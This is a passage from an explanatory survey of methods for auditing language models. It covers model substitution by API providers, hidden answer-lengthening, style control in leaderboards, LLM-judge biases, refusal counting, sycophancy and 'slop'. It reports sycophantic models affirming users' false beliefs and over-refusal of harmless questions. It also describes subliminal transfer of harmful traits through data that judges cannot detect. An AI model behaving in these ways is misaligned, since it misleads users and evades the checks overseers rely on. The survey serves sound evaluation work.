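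To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 audits and found the count that was exceeded in no more than 5% of them. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8. If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, fewer than one in 200 of the genuine model's responses would score above 3, so most of the threshold allows for differences in how the model is served.

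Leaving a setting that an honest provider uses out of the audit's honest configurations can lead to a false accusation. The developer of Qwen3.8 27B applies a presence penalty on its own platform. When Mei and colleagues removed penalties from the honest configurations, the method flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits based on short responses, compared with 3.5% when penalties were included.

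They tested the method on 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B that they had reason to consider honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every endpoint, and at most 0.4% for 22 of them. To measure power, they mixed 10% of real responses from other models into responses from the genuine one. The method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These are the results for Qwen, for responses of up to 30 tokens and for responses of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings:

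| Substitute for Qwen3.8 27B | Short responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

For Gemma, power was at least 0.89 in all six settings. All three weak results involve the previous release of the Qwen model, which a provider might well have available. In longer responses, the method detected that release 69% of the time when it came from one platform and never when it came from another, probably because the platforms' default settings differed. Doubling the number of requests raised the first detection rate to 93% but left the second at zero.

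The false-alarm figures also leave out ten endpoints that used 4-bit parameters, added their own system prompt, or did not apply the requested temperature. One Qwen endpoint that openly adds a system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of replacing the model.

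Likelihood tests like these use every token in a response, including words that no one would think to count. The audit by Mei and colleagues cost less than \$0.16 in API charges. But the result is a single number, which doesn't show how the responses differ. The auditor also needs the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A count of headings or stock phrases works on any service, and anyone can check it by reading the responses, but it may not detect a close substitute. An auditor with access to the parameters can use a likelihood test to detect a difference and feature counts to describe it.

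### Services that lengthen their answers

A provider that charges by the token can also earn more by making the requested model write longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden changes to prompts or models could make answers at least ten times as long, often without making them look unnatural. Length alone is poor evidence of such changes, because a customer doesn't know how long the answer would have been without them.

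Chen and colleagues audit a service by sending each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. The request should make the answer much longer under normal service, but add little if the provider has already stretched the answer. They traced this to the probability of the token that ends a response, which drops sharply with the first push for length and barely drops with further pushes.

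They measure the relative gain in length as

$$R = \frac{\max(L_1 - L_0,\ 0)}{L_0 + 1},$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the numbers of tokens without and with the request. An answer that grows from 100 tokens to 220 has a gain of 1.19. One that grows from 1,000 to 1,150 has a gain of 0.15. A question scores 0 if the gain is above 0.6, 1 if it is smaller, and 2 if the answer doesn't grow at all. The audit adds the three highest scores and flags the service if they total 3 or more.

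In tests on four open models, the audit flagged 85% of manipulated services, averaged over different shares of manipulated requests. The false-positive rate averaged below 2%, but reached 7.3% for Qwen3 32B with the harmless system prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

Chen and colleagues then audited 15 third-party services that advertised OpenAI models and flagged seven. They stress that a flag doesn't prove that a provider lengthened its answers on purpose. Another reason for caution is that all seven flagged services were among the ten offering GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 or their variants, while the four offering GPT-4o mini had no suspicious answers. Six of the seven had the minimum score of 3.

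The newer models may simply respond less to a request for a longer answer. Chen and colleagues set the 0.6 cut-off using open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. If a genuine model had a small gain on 10% of questions, about a third of audits would find small gains on at least three of the 20 questions, which is enough for a flag. Sending the same questions to OpenAI's own API would help distinguish a model's normal behaviour from a reseller's interference.

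## Separating style from quality in model rankings

Longer answers can also raise a model's place in public rankings. Many rankings come from pairwise comparisons, in which a voter sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. The voter may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. If voters tend to pick longer or more heavily formatted answers, a model can climb the ranking without giving better answers. Style control is a statistical correction that tries to remove this advantage.

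### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Ranking the models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}.$$

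A program finds the strengths that make the votes most probable. If A's strength is 0.4 higher than B's, A should win 60% of their contests. Leaderboards often multiply the strengths by about 174 and add a constant, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 0.4 then becomes 69 points.

Strength here means only a tendency to win votes. Models that give correct answers will get high strengths if voters reward correctness, and so will models that use a lot of bold type if voters reward that.

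### Adding style to the formula

Style control adds a term for each style feature. The log-odds that A beats B, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's, become

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f, \qquad z_f = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two answers' values for a feature, such as length in tokens, and $\gamma_f$ is a coefficient for how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 200. The normalised difference is $400/800 = 0.5$. If the coefficient is 1 and the models are equally strong, the log-odds of A winning are 0.5, so the longer answer wins 62% of the time.

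Dividing the difference in token counts by their sum expresses it relative to the answers' combined length. A 20-token difference is only 0.02 on this scale for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

The calculation can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the model's answers vary in length from one question to the next. Suppose models A and B are compared 200 times. In 100 comparisons their answers are equally long, and A wins 50. In the other 100, A's answer is three times as long as B's, and A wins 62. A wins 56% of the votes overall, which puts it about 42 points ahead without style control. With style control, the calculation gives the two models equal strength and gives length a coefficient of about 1. If A's answers had always been three times as long as B's and neither model had been compared with any other, the calculation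 could not have separated the effect of length from A's strength.

### Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval

The idea came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. In 2024, its developers introduced a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were no longer than the reference's. Their scale for length was

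$$z = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_A - L_B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. This scale uses the absolute gap. If $\sigma$ is 400 tokens, answers of 600 and 200 tokens differ by 0.76, but answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by only 0.05, the same as answers of 520 and 500.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the approach to human votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran. Users wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS added the proportional differences in length, headers, bold type and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula, and rescaled them so that the coefficients could be compared:

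| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models were equally strong and formatted their answers the same way, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. Lists seemed to matter more when length was left out of the analysis, because answers with more lists are usually longer.

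When the formula included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first.

Arena later extended the correction to emoji and tone. *Sentiment Control* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. That version of Llama shows why developers might care about style. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

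Style control now appears to be Arena's default for chat. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes differently there than in chat. This implies that chat rankings already used style control. Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests partway through. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

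### Evidence from a French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied a wider range of features on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed about 137,000 votes on French conversations with 116 models, leaving out ties. In 11% of cases the conversation had continued after the vote, so they measured only the text the user had seen when voting.

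The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a difference of one standard deviation in each formatting feature. The first column gives estimates with each feature analyzed separately, the second with all five analyzed together, and the third with length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure added. All three adjust for which models were competing.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
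|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An 11% rise in the odds would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. The estimates for headers and lists shrink most as other features are added to the formula, because these features tend to appear together in long answers. The final estimate for lists is not statistically significant. An arena that controlled only for lists would therefore attribute much of the effect of bold type and length to lists.

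Vocabulary variety had a larger association (+16.8%) than any formatting feature. Zilinskas and colleagues averaged this measure over successive 50-word windows to keep length from distorting it. The result held when they removed function words or capitalised words, though a varied vocabulary could still reflect more specific content.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that length added 8.3% to the odds. Their coefficient isn't comparable with LMSYS's larger one from 2024, because they used absolute differences in length. The association was much stronger among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), as one would expect if voters notice proportional differences.

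Bold type also mattered less in longer conversations. With all the features in the formula, bold type raised the odds by 15.8% when users voted after a single exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Users may rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. However, users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways.

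The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. It lowered gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, by 48 places and raised GPT-5.3 by 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard uses its own correction for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, turning that correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Tastes of LLM judges

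Many evaluations use LLM judges because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other was in markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so a judge with no preference would score zero.

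The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only 0.10 for GPT-4o. By comparison, the order of the answers made almost no difference to any judge.

To check whether people shared the preference, Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

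Sixty verdicts give only a rough estimate of the human preference. Even if all 60 were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the true figure could be from 44% to 69%. The real uncertainty is larger because only two annotators took part and both judged the same pairs. The gap is convincing for the judge at 97%, but less so for the one at 73%.

The same judges disagreed about length. Soumik expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should not have changed the verdict. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred the longer versions, with scores of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones at −0.12. When Soumik cut answers short so that they lost content, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Judges can therefore recognise more complete answers and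 still overrate padded ones. A single correction for length would suit some judges better than others.

Appearance can even lead judges to pick the worse answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on questions designed by others so that the better-looking answer is worse. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, less often than chance. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. On an easier set of questions, the median judge was right 89% of the time, so they weren't generally incompetent.

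### Learning preferences from votes

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 Arena has also ranked models using reward models, which predict its users' votes. Developers use similar models to score responses during training, and a reward model can learn the voters' preferences in style.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Early in training, a model predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. It had quickly learned that longer answers usually win. With more training, it got better at predicting when voters would prefer the shorter answer, without getting worse on the other pairs. The models' choices were still more closely related to length than the voters'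 were.

Wang and colleagues then tested the models on other sets of preferences, using the same four style features as LMSYS. Style control made a large difference when the labels came from Chatbot Arena users or GPT-4, but very little when they came from trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines. When they controlled for length alone, formatting alone, and both, they found that formatting had less influence than length and that controlling for both worked best. This agrees with the 2024 Arena analysis, but not with the French data, where bold type remained important after Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length.

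The instructions given to a judge may also affect how much style influences its scores. Wang and colleagues used their models to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, scores without length control rose strongly with answer length. On Arena-Hard, style control hardly changed the results. Arena-Hard's prompt tells the judge to look for concise answers and to write its own answer first.

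### Checking particular rankings

An overall correction doesn't show whether a particular result depends on length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) checked this in two ways for several pairs of models on AlpacaEval, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. The first check used only prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the reference answer's length. The second used all the prompts and a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length.

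All three judges ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B. Its longer answers could have explained the ranking, but it stayed ahead in both length checks with every judge. The judges also ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers averaged 1,471 characters, compared with 2,577 for Qwen3-235B. Under length control, however, the winner depended on the judge and the method, and two of the three judges preferred Opus on prompts where the two models' answers were similar in length.

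In another case the two checks disagreed. Haiku preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, both originally and on the prompts with similar lengths, but the regression put Flash ahead, with a win rate of 86.3% to Flash-Lite's 85.4%. Restricting the comparison to prompts with similar lengths discards many prompts, and those that remain may be unusual. The regression keeps them all but relies on assumptions about how length affects votes. An auditor can trust a ranking more if it holds under both checks.

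### The case against removing style

The main objection to style control is that formatting and length can make an answer better. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one omits. In such cases, style control penalises a model for giving a better answer.

The style-control formula can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of qualities that often come with length. Suppose voters care only about correctness, and a model is more often correct when it writes out its reasoning. Its longer answers will win more votes, so length will get a positive coefficient even though no voter cares about it. Style control will then remove some of the model's credit for being correct. LMSYS gives written-out reasoning as an example of this problem and acknowledges that its analysis can't rule it out.

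Some of the evidence fits the objection. On Compar:IA, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for coding requests but lowered them by 6.1% for writing tasks, as we would expect if voters reward formatting where it is useful. Tone can also be part of the task. Arena found that very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn, although learning from a text is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers.

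If formatting mainly misled voters, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to the results of tests with right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks, and correcting for formatting slightly weakened the agreement with all seven. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after also correcting for length and language. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the index had no scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the comparison left out the largest changes in rank. These results give no reason to think that the corrected ranking measures capability better.

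Defenders of style control can reply that voters and judges also reward style when it adds nothing. Most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown even though the content was the same. Longer answers aren't reliably better either. In a set of programming problems that Wang and colleagues examined, the correlation between length and correctness was close to zero or slightly negative for three models and −0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku, whose shorter answers were usually correct.

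The corrected ranking estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This is useful to a company that will impose its own format, but someone choosing a chatbot to use as it comes may care more about the original ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the correction removes. A large gap between the two shows that a model's position depends on style, but not whether that style is helpful.

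### Restyling the same answer

Researchers can answer part of the question with an experiment that changes the style and keeps the content. They make a plain and a formatted version of one answer and check that both contain the same information. Each voter then compares one version, chosen at random, with the same rival answer. Any consistent difference in votes must come from the formatting, because nothing else differs. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in 2026.

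Such an experiment needs far more than 60 verdicts. In the simplest design, voters choose directly between the two versions. If bold type raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, a researcher would need about 2,900 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Sixty votes would be enough only if about 68% of voters preferred the formatted version.

People may prefer the formatted version because it is easier to read, so a clear preference for it wouldn't settle whether formatting is a bias or a benefit. The researcher would also have to measure whether formatting helps, for example by asking readers questions about the answer or timing how long they take to find a fact in it. If readers of the formatted version do better, controlling for style would remove a real difference in quality. The case for style control is much stronger if they do no better but still vote for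 the formatted version.

Length is harder to test, since a longer version nearly always contains more information. Soumik's solution, testing padding and missing content separately, is reasonable. But someone has to decide which sentences are padding, and a beginner may need an explanation that an expert would cut.

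## What form checks miss and when content checks are needed

Someone has to read a model's output to decide which sentences are padding, or whether the model refused a request, encouraged a user's mistake or wrote an article with no substance. Auditors often count words instead because it takes less effort, but the count is useful only as long as the words and the behaviour occur together.

### Counting refusals

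Developers want models to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, so evaluators measure how often a model refuses each kind. The easiest method is phrase matching, in which a program flags a response as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "as an AI".

Phrase matching mislabels some responses as refusals. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster. Their phrase list counted the response as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Phrase matching also misses refusals that are worded unusually. If someone asks for a fake doctor's note and the model replies, "A better plan is to ask your manager for the day off", it has refused without using any phrase on the list.

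In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 responses, 100 of which are refusals. The list catches 90 of the refusals and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 responses. The reported refusal rate is therefore 13.5%, when the true rate is 10%, and one flag in three is wrong. If the list had wrongly flagged only 10 responses, those errors would have offset the 10 missed refusals, and the reported rate would have been exactly right. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the individual flags are correct.

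Röttger and colleagues compared phrase matching with human labels and with GPT-4 as an LLM judge. They wrote 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", that resemble dangerous ones. Human annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In one partial refusal, the model called killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggested ways to pass the time. The table shows the share of responses that each method counted as full or partial refusals.

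| Model | Harmless: people | Harmless: phrases | Harmless: judge | Unsafe: people | Unsafe: phrases | Unsafe: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 without | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 100% | 95.5% | 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B without | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
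| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 88.0% |

These are totals, so they give only the minimum number of errors. For GPT-4, the list flagged 33 responses to harmless questions and people found 21 refusals, so at least 12 flags were wrong. For Mistral without a safety prompt, people found 72 refusals of unsafe requests and the list flagged 15, so it missed at least 57. Even so, all three methods put the five models in the same order on harmless questions.

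The judge wasn't clearly better than the list. On unsafe requests to Llama 2 without a system prompt, the judge missed at least 54 refusals and the list missed at least 9. On harmless questions, the judge's main weakness was that it seldom detected partial refusals. Its figures for full refusals of those questions were within eight percentage points of the human figures for every model.

Phrase matching works best on models that refuse in set phrases. *SCANS* (2024) tested a method for reducing needless refusals on two small models and found that phrase matching gave nearly the same refusal rates as three human assessors. The method changed the models' internal activity, which seemed to make their refusals more formulaic and so easier to match.

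Phrase matching works poorly for some other tasks. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models were asked to edit human-written texts, some of which were offensive, and sometimes refused. An LLM judge detected these refusals better than phrase matching did, perhaps because an edited text can contain an "I cannot" from the original. The judge assessed each response twice, and one "yes" was enough to flag it as a refusal. This catches more refusals than a single assessment, but also produces more false flags. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes another option, using small existing classifiers trained to recognise refusals.

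Newer judges are more accurate. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether models had complied with harmful requests fully, partly or not at all, and it agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 responses. The labels were based on what each response provided, because a model may announce a refusal and then help, or claim to help and provide something else.

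Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is rare, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two readers each flag 5 of 100 responses, but never the same ones. They agree on 90% of the responses, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. The judge's kappa in the refusal study was 0.86, which is high.

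### Praise and false agreement

Suppose a user writes that cooked rice keeps for nine days. One model replies, "Great question! It's closer to four." Another replies, "Yes, nine days is fine." A check that counts praise phrases flags only the first reply, even though it corrects the user's mistake and the second endorses it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate users when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues list four signs: agreement without support, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and giving up an answer under pressure without new evidence. Counting phrases can help detect only the praise, and can't determine whether it was deserved.

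Training a model to sound friendly can make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues report that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to sound warmer. On consequential tasks, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

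In this experiment, a count of warm phrases would probably have risen along with the errors. But a developer could also train a model to be both warm and accurate, and its count might be just as high. To tell the two models apart, an auditor can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in the neutral version and 70 in the other, the wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

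Sycophancy also occurs in advice, where there may be no correct answer to check against. Wu and colleagues summarise a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), published in *Science*, in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. This is a relative figure, so if people had affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would have affirmed about 60%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Those who received validating advice became more certain that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship. They also preferred and trusted the validating assistants more, so satisfaction ratings would have been higher for the assistants with the worse effect. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which responses that matched a user's stated view often got higher ratings. Training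 on such ratings can therefore reward agreement over accuracy.

A model that changes its answer when a user objects isn't always being sycophantic, because the user may be right. The benchmark SycEval therefore separates changes towards a correct answer from changes towards an incorrect one. Wu and colleagues report that a test of ten models in medical conversations with increasingly insistent users ranked models differently from SycEval. A model that resists pressure on one subject may give in on another, so auditors should test the kind of conversation they care about.

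### Text that isn't worth reading

People use the word "slop" for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from AI. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) lists seven problems in three groups, based on how 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, linguistics and philosophy defined the term. Three professional copy-editors then marked these problems in news articles and short answers to search questions. People wrote some of the articles, because human writing can read as slop too.

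The table shows how closely the editors agreed on whether a text had each problem. The measure, Gwet's AC1, resembles kappa but depends less on how common a label is.

| Group | Problem | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of information | Little substance for the length | 0.55 |
| Usefulness of information | Irrelevant material | 0.24 |
| Quality of information | Factual errors | 0.75 |
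| Quality of information | Bias | 0.73 |
| Style | Repetition and set patterns | 0.15 |
| Style | Poor coherence | 0.51 |
| Style | Unsuitable tone, including wordiness | 0.24 |

The editors agreed least about repetition and set patterns. Programs can measure both and count repeats exactly, but readers still disagree about how much repetition is too much. Agreement was poor for every problem, with no kappa value above 0.18.

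Before marking the problems in a text, each editor also judged whether the text as a whole was slop. Kappa for this judgment ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across the three pairs of editors, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict. They agreed more on which passages had problems. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's. Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to be labeled slop, with a correlation of 0.63.

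Which problems mattered depended on the text's purpose. In news articles, the overall label was associated with irrelevance, thin substance, bias, poor coherence and unsuitable tone. In the short answers, the strongest predictors of the label were factual errors and poor structure.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues then tried to predict the overall label from automatic measures. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without the label. Guessing gives 0.5. Grammatical features alone gave the best results, 0.64 with one statistical method and 0.68 with another. An AUROC of 0.68 means that the method would misorder about one such pair in three.

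LLM judges did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors but labelled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while people labelled about 35%. The models' kappa with the human labels was close to zero. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about each problem separately, it found at least one passage in 80% of news articles, close to the human figure of 82%. Its precision was 0.81, but flagging every article would have given a precision of 0.82 and missed none.

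Slop may still be measurable despite these poor results. The editors disagreed so much in their overall labels that no program could have matched all three. An auditor would do better to ask separate questions about factual errors, relevance and repetition, and to treat whether a text is slop as a matter of opinion.

### Traits that leave no visible sign

Sometimes neither the form nor the content of a text shows how it will affect a model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers never mentioned them. Students also picked up harmful tendencies this way, and LLM judges that inspected the data could not reliably detect the trait. The effect depended on the teacher and student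 starting from the same or a closely matched model. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens that teachers with different traits would have generated differently, and found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. An auditor who suspects this kind of transfer should test the student's behaviour, because reading the training data may not reveal it.

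### When the style changes and the behaviour stays

Even a form check that works well today can fail after a model update. Li and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in between 0% and 4% by early 2026. A program that searched only for apologies would have wrongly reported that these models had almost stopped refusing. The models in the study, most of them recent, failed to comply with 77% of the harmful requests.

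A longer list of phrases would have worked better, because in 90% of the refusals in the study, the model still said explicitly that it would not help. In the other 10%, the user had to infer it. In 39% of refusals, the model also offered a safer alternative, which a program that searches for phrases can misclassify as ordinary help.

Two sizes of the same model can differ as well. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, so counting apologies would make the larger model seem to refuse far more often. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the rates of such features changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average when Li and colleagues repeated the study with 13 of the models and a partly different set of prompts.

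In the invented example above, suppose an update changes how the model refuses but not how often. The list now catches 30 of the 100 refusals and still wrongly flags 45 other responses. The reported rate falls from 13.5% to 7.5%, and an auditor might wrongly credit the developer with reducing needless refusals.

Many models can write out their reasoning in a separate block before they answer, and developers can turn this thinking mode off. A form check can confirm that the block is gone, but a content check is needed to see whether the reasoning is gone too. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with thinking off or, in one case, at its minimum, and found that much of the reasoning had moved into the answer. An LLM judge found explicit reasoning in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to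 open-ended questions.

A stricter instruction to answer without any reasoning cut these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%, so it changed the models' behaviour, but less than the missing block suggests. It also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points on average across the five models whose thinking was fully off. The study covers only visible text, so a model that wrote nothing before its answer may still have done the same reasoning internally.

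The position of the reasoning can change too. Lei and colleagues made four models begin their responses with "The answer is", so that an answer came first. In 1,325 of 8,000 responses to open-ended questions, the model later gave an answer that differed from its first one, at least in wording. A program that looked for reasoning only before the answer would miss any that came after it, so the researchers had the judge read all the text outside the first answer.

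A form check can also pass nonsensical text. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that required bullets and a user who wanted numbers. They then altered the model's internal activity to make it follow the system prompt. Under one setting, their program counted 27.6% of responses as successes, but 98.3% of all responses were endless repetition, so at least 94% of the apparent successes were broken text. The researchers fixed this by adding another form check that excluded repetitive and otherwise broken responses before they counted successes.

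Rewording can remove a pattern without fixing the problem behind it. If a user asks a second model to tidy up a flattering reply, the new version may lose "Great question!" but keep the false agreement. A classifier trained on paraphrases can often still identify the original model, but a fixed list of phrases can't adapt to new wording. Rewording can also change the content unintentionally. Wu and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), who found that models changed writers' intended meaning even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

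### Content checks have faults too

Human readers are expensive. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their editors \$35 to \$45 an hour, and a news article of about 870 words took 10 to 15 minutes, which comes to roughly \$6 to \$11 per article. At that rate, having three people read 1,000 articles would cost between \$17,500 and \$34,000. LLM judges make reading on that scale practical, but unlike a phrase search, every judgement requires a model to process the whole response.

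Judges also disagree with people and with one another, particularly on questions of interpretation. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label the same refusals. The two judges agreed perfectly on whether a refusal contained an apology, but kappa was only 0.41 on whether it suggested a morally better course of action. Human annotators had found 20 such suggestions. Opus identified 6 of them and labelled the other 14 only as offering or providing an alternative.

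A label can be too broad even when everyone applies it consistently. Li and colleagues' empathy category includes concern for a user in distress. It also includes replies that respond to a violent request by suggesting the user see a mental health professional, which the user could easily take as an insult. The rate of "empathy" alone therefore doesn't show whether the model was kind.

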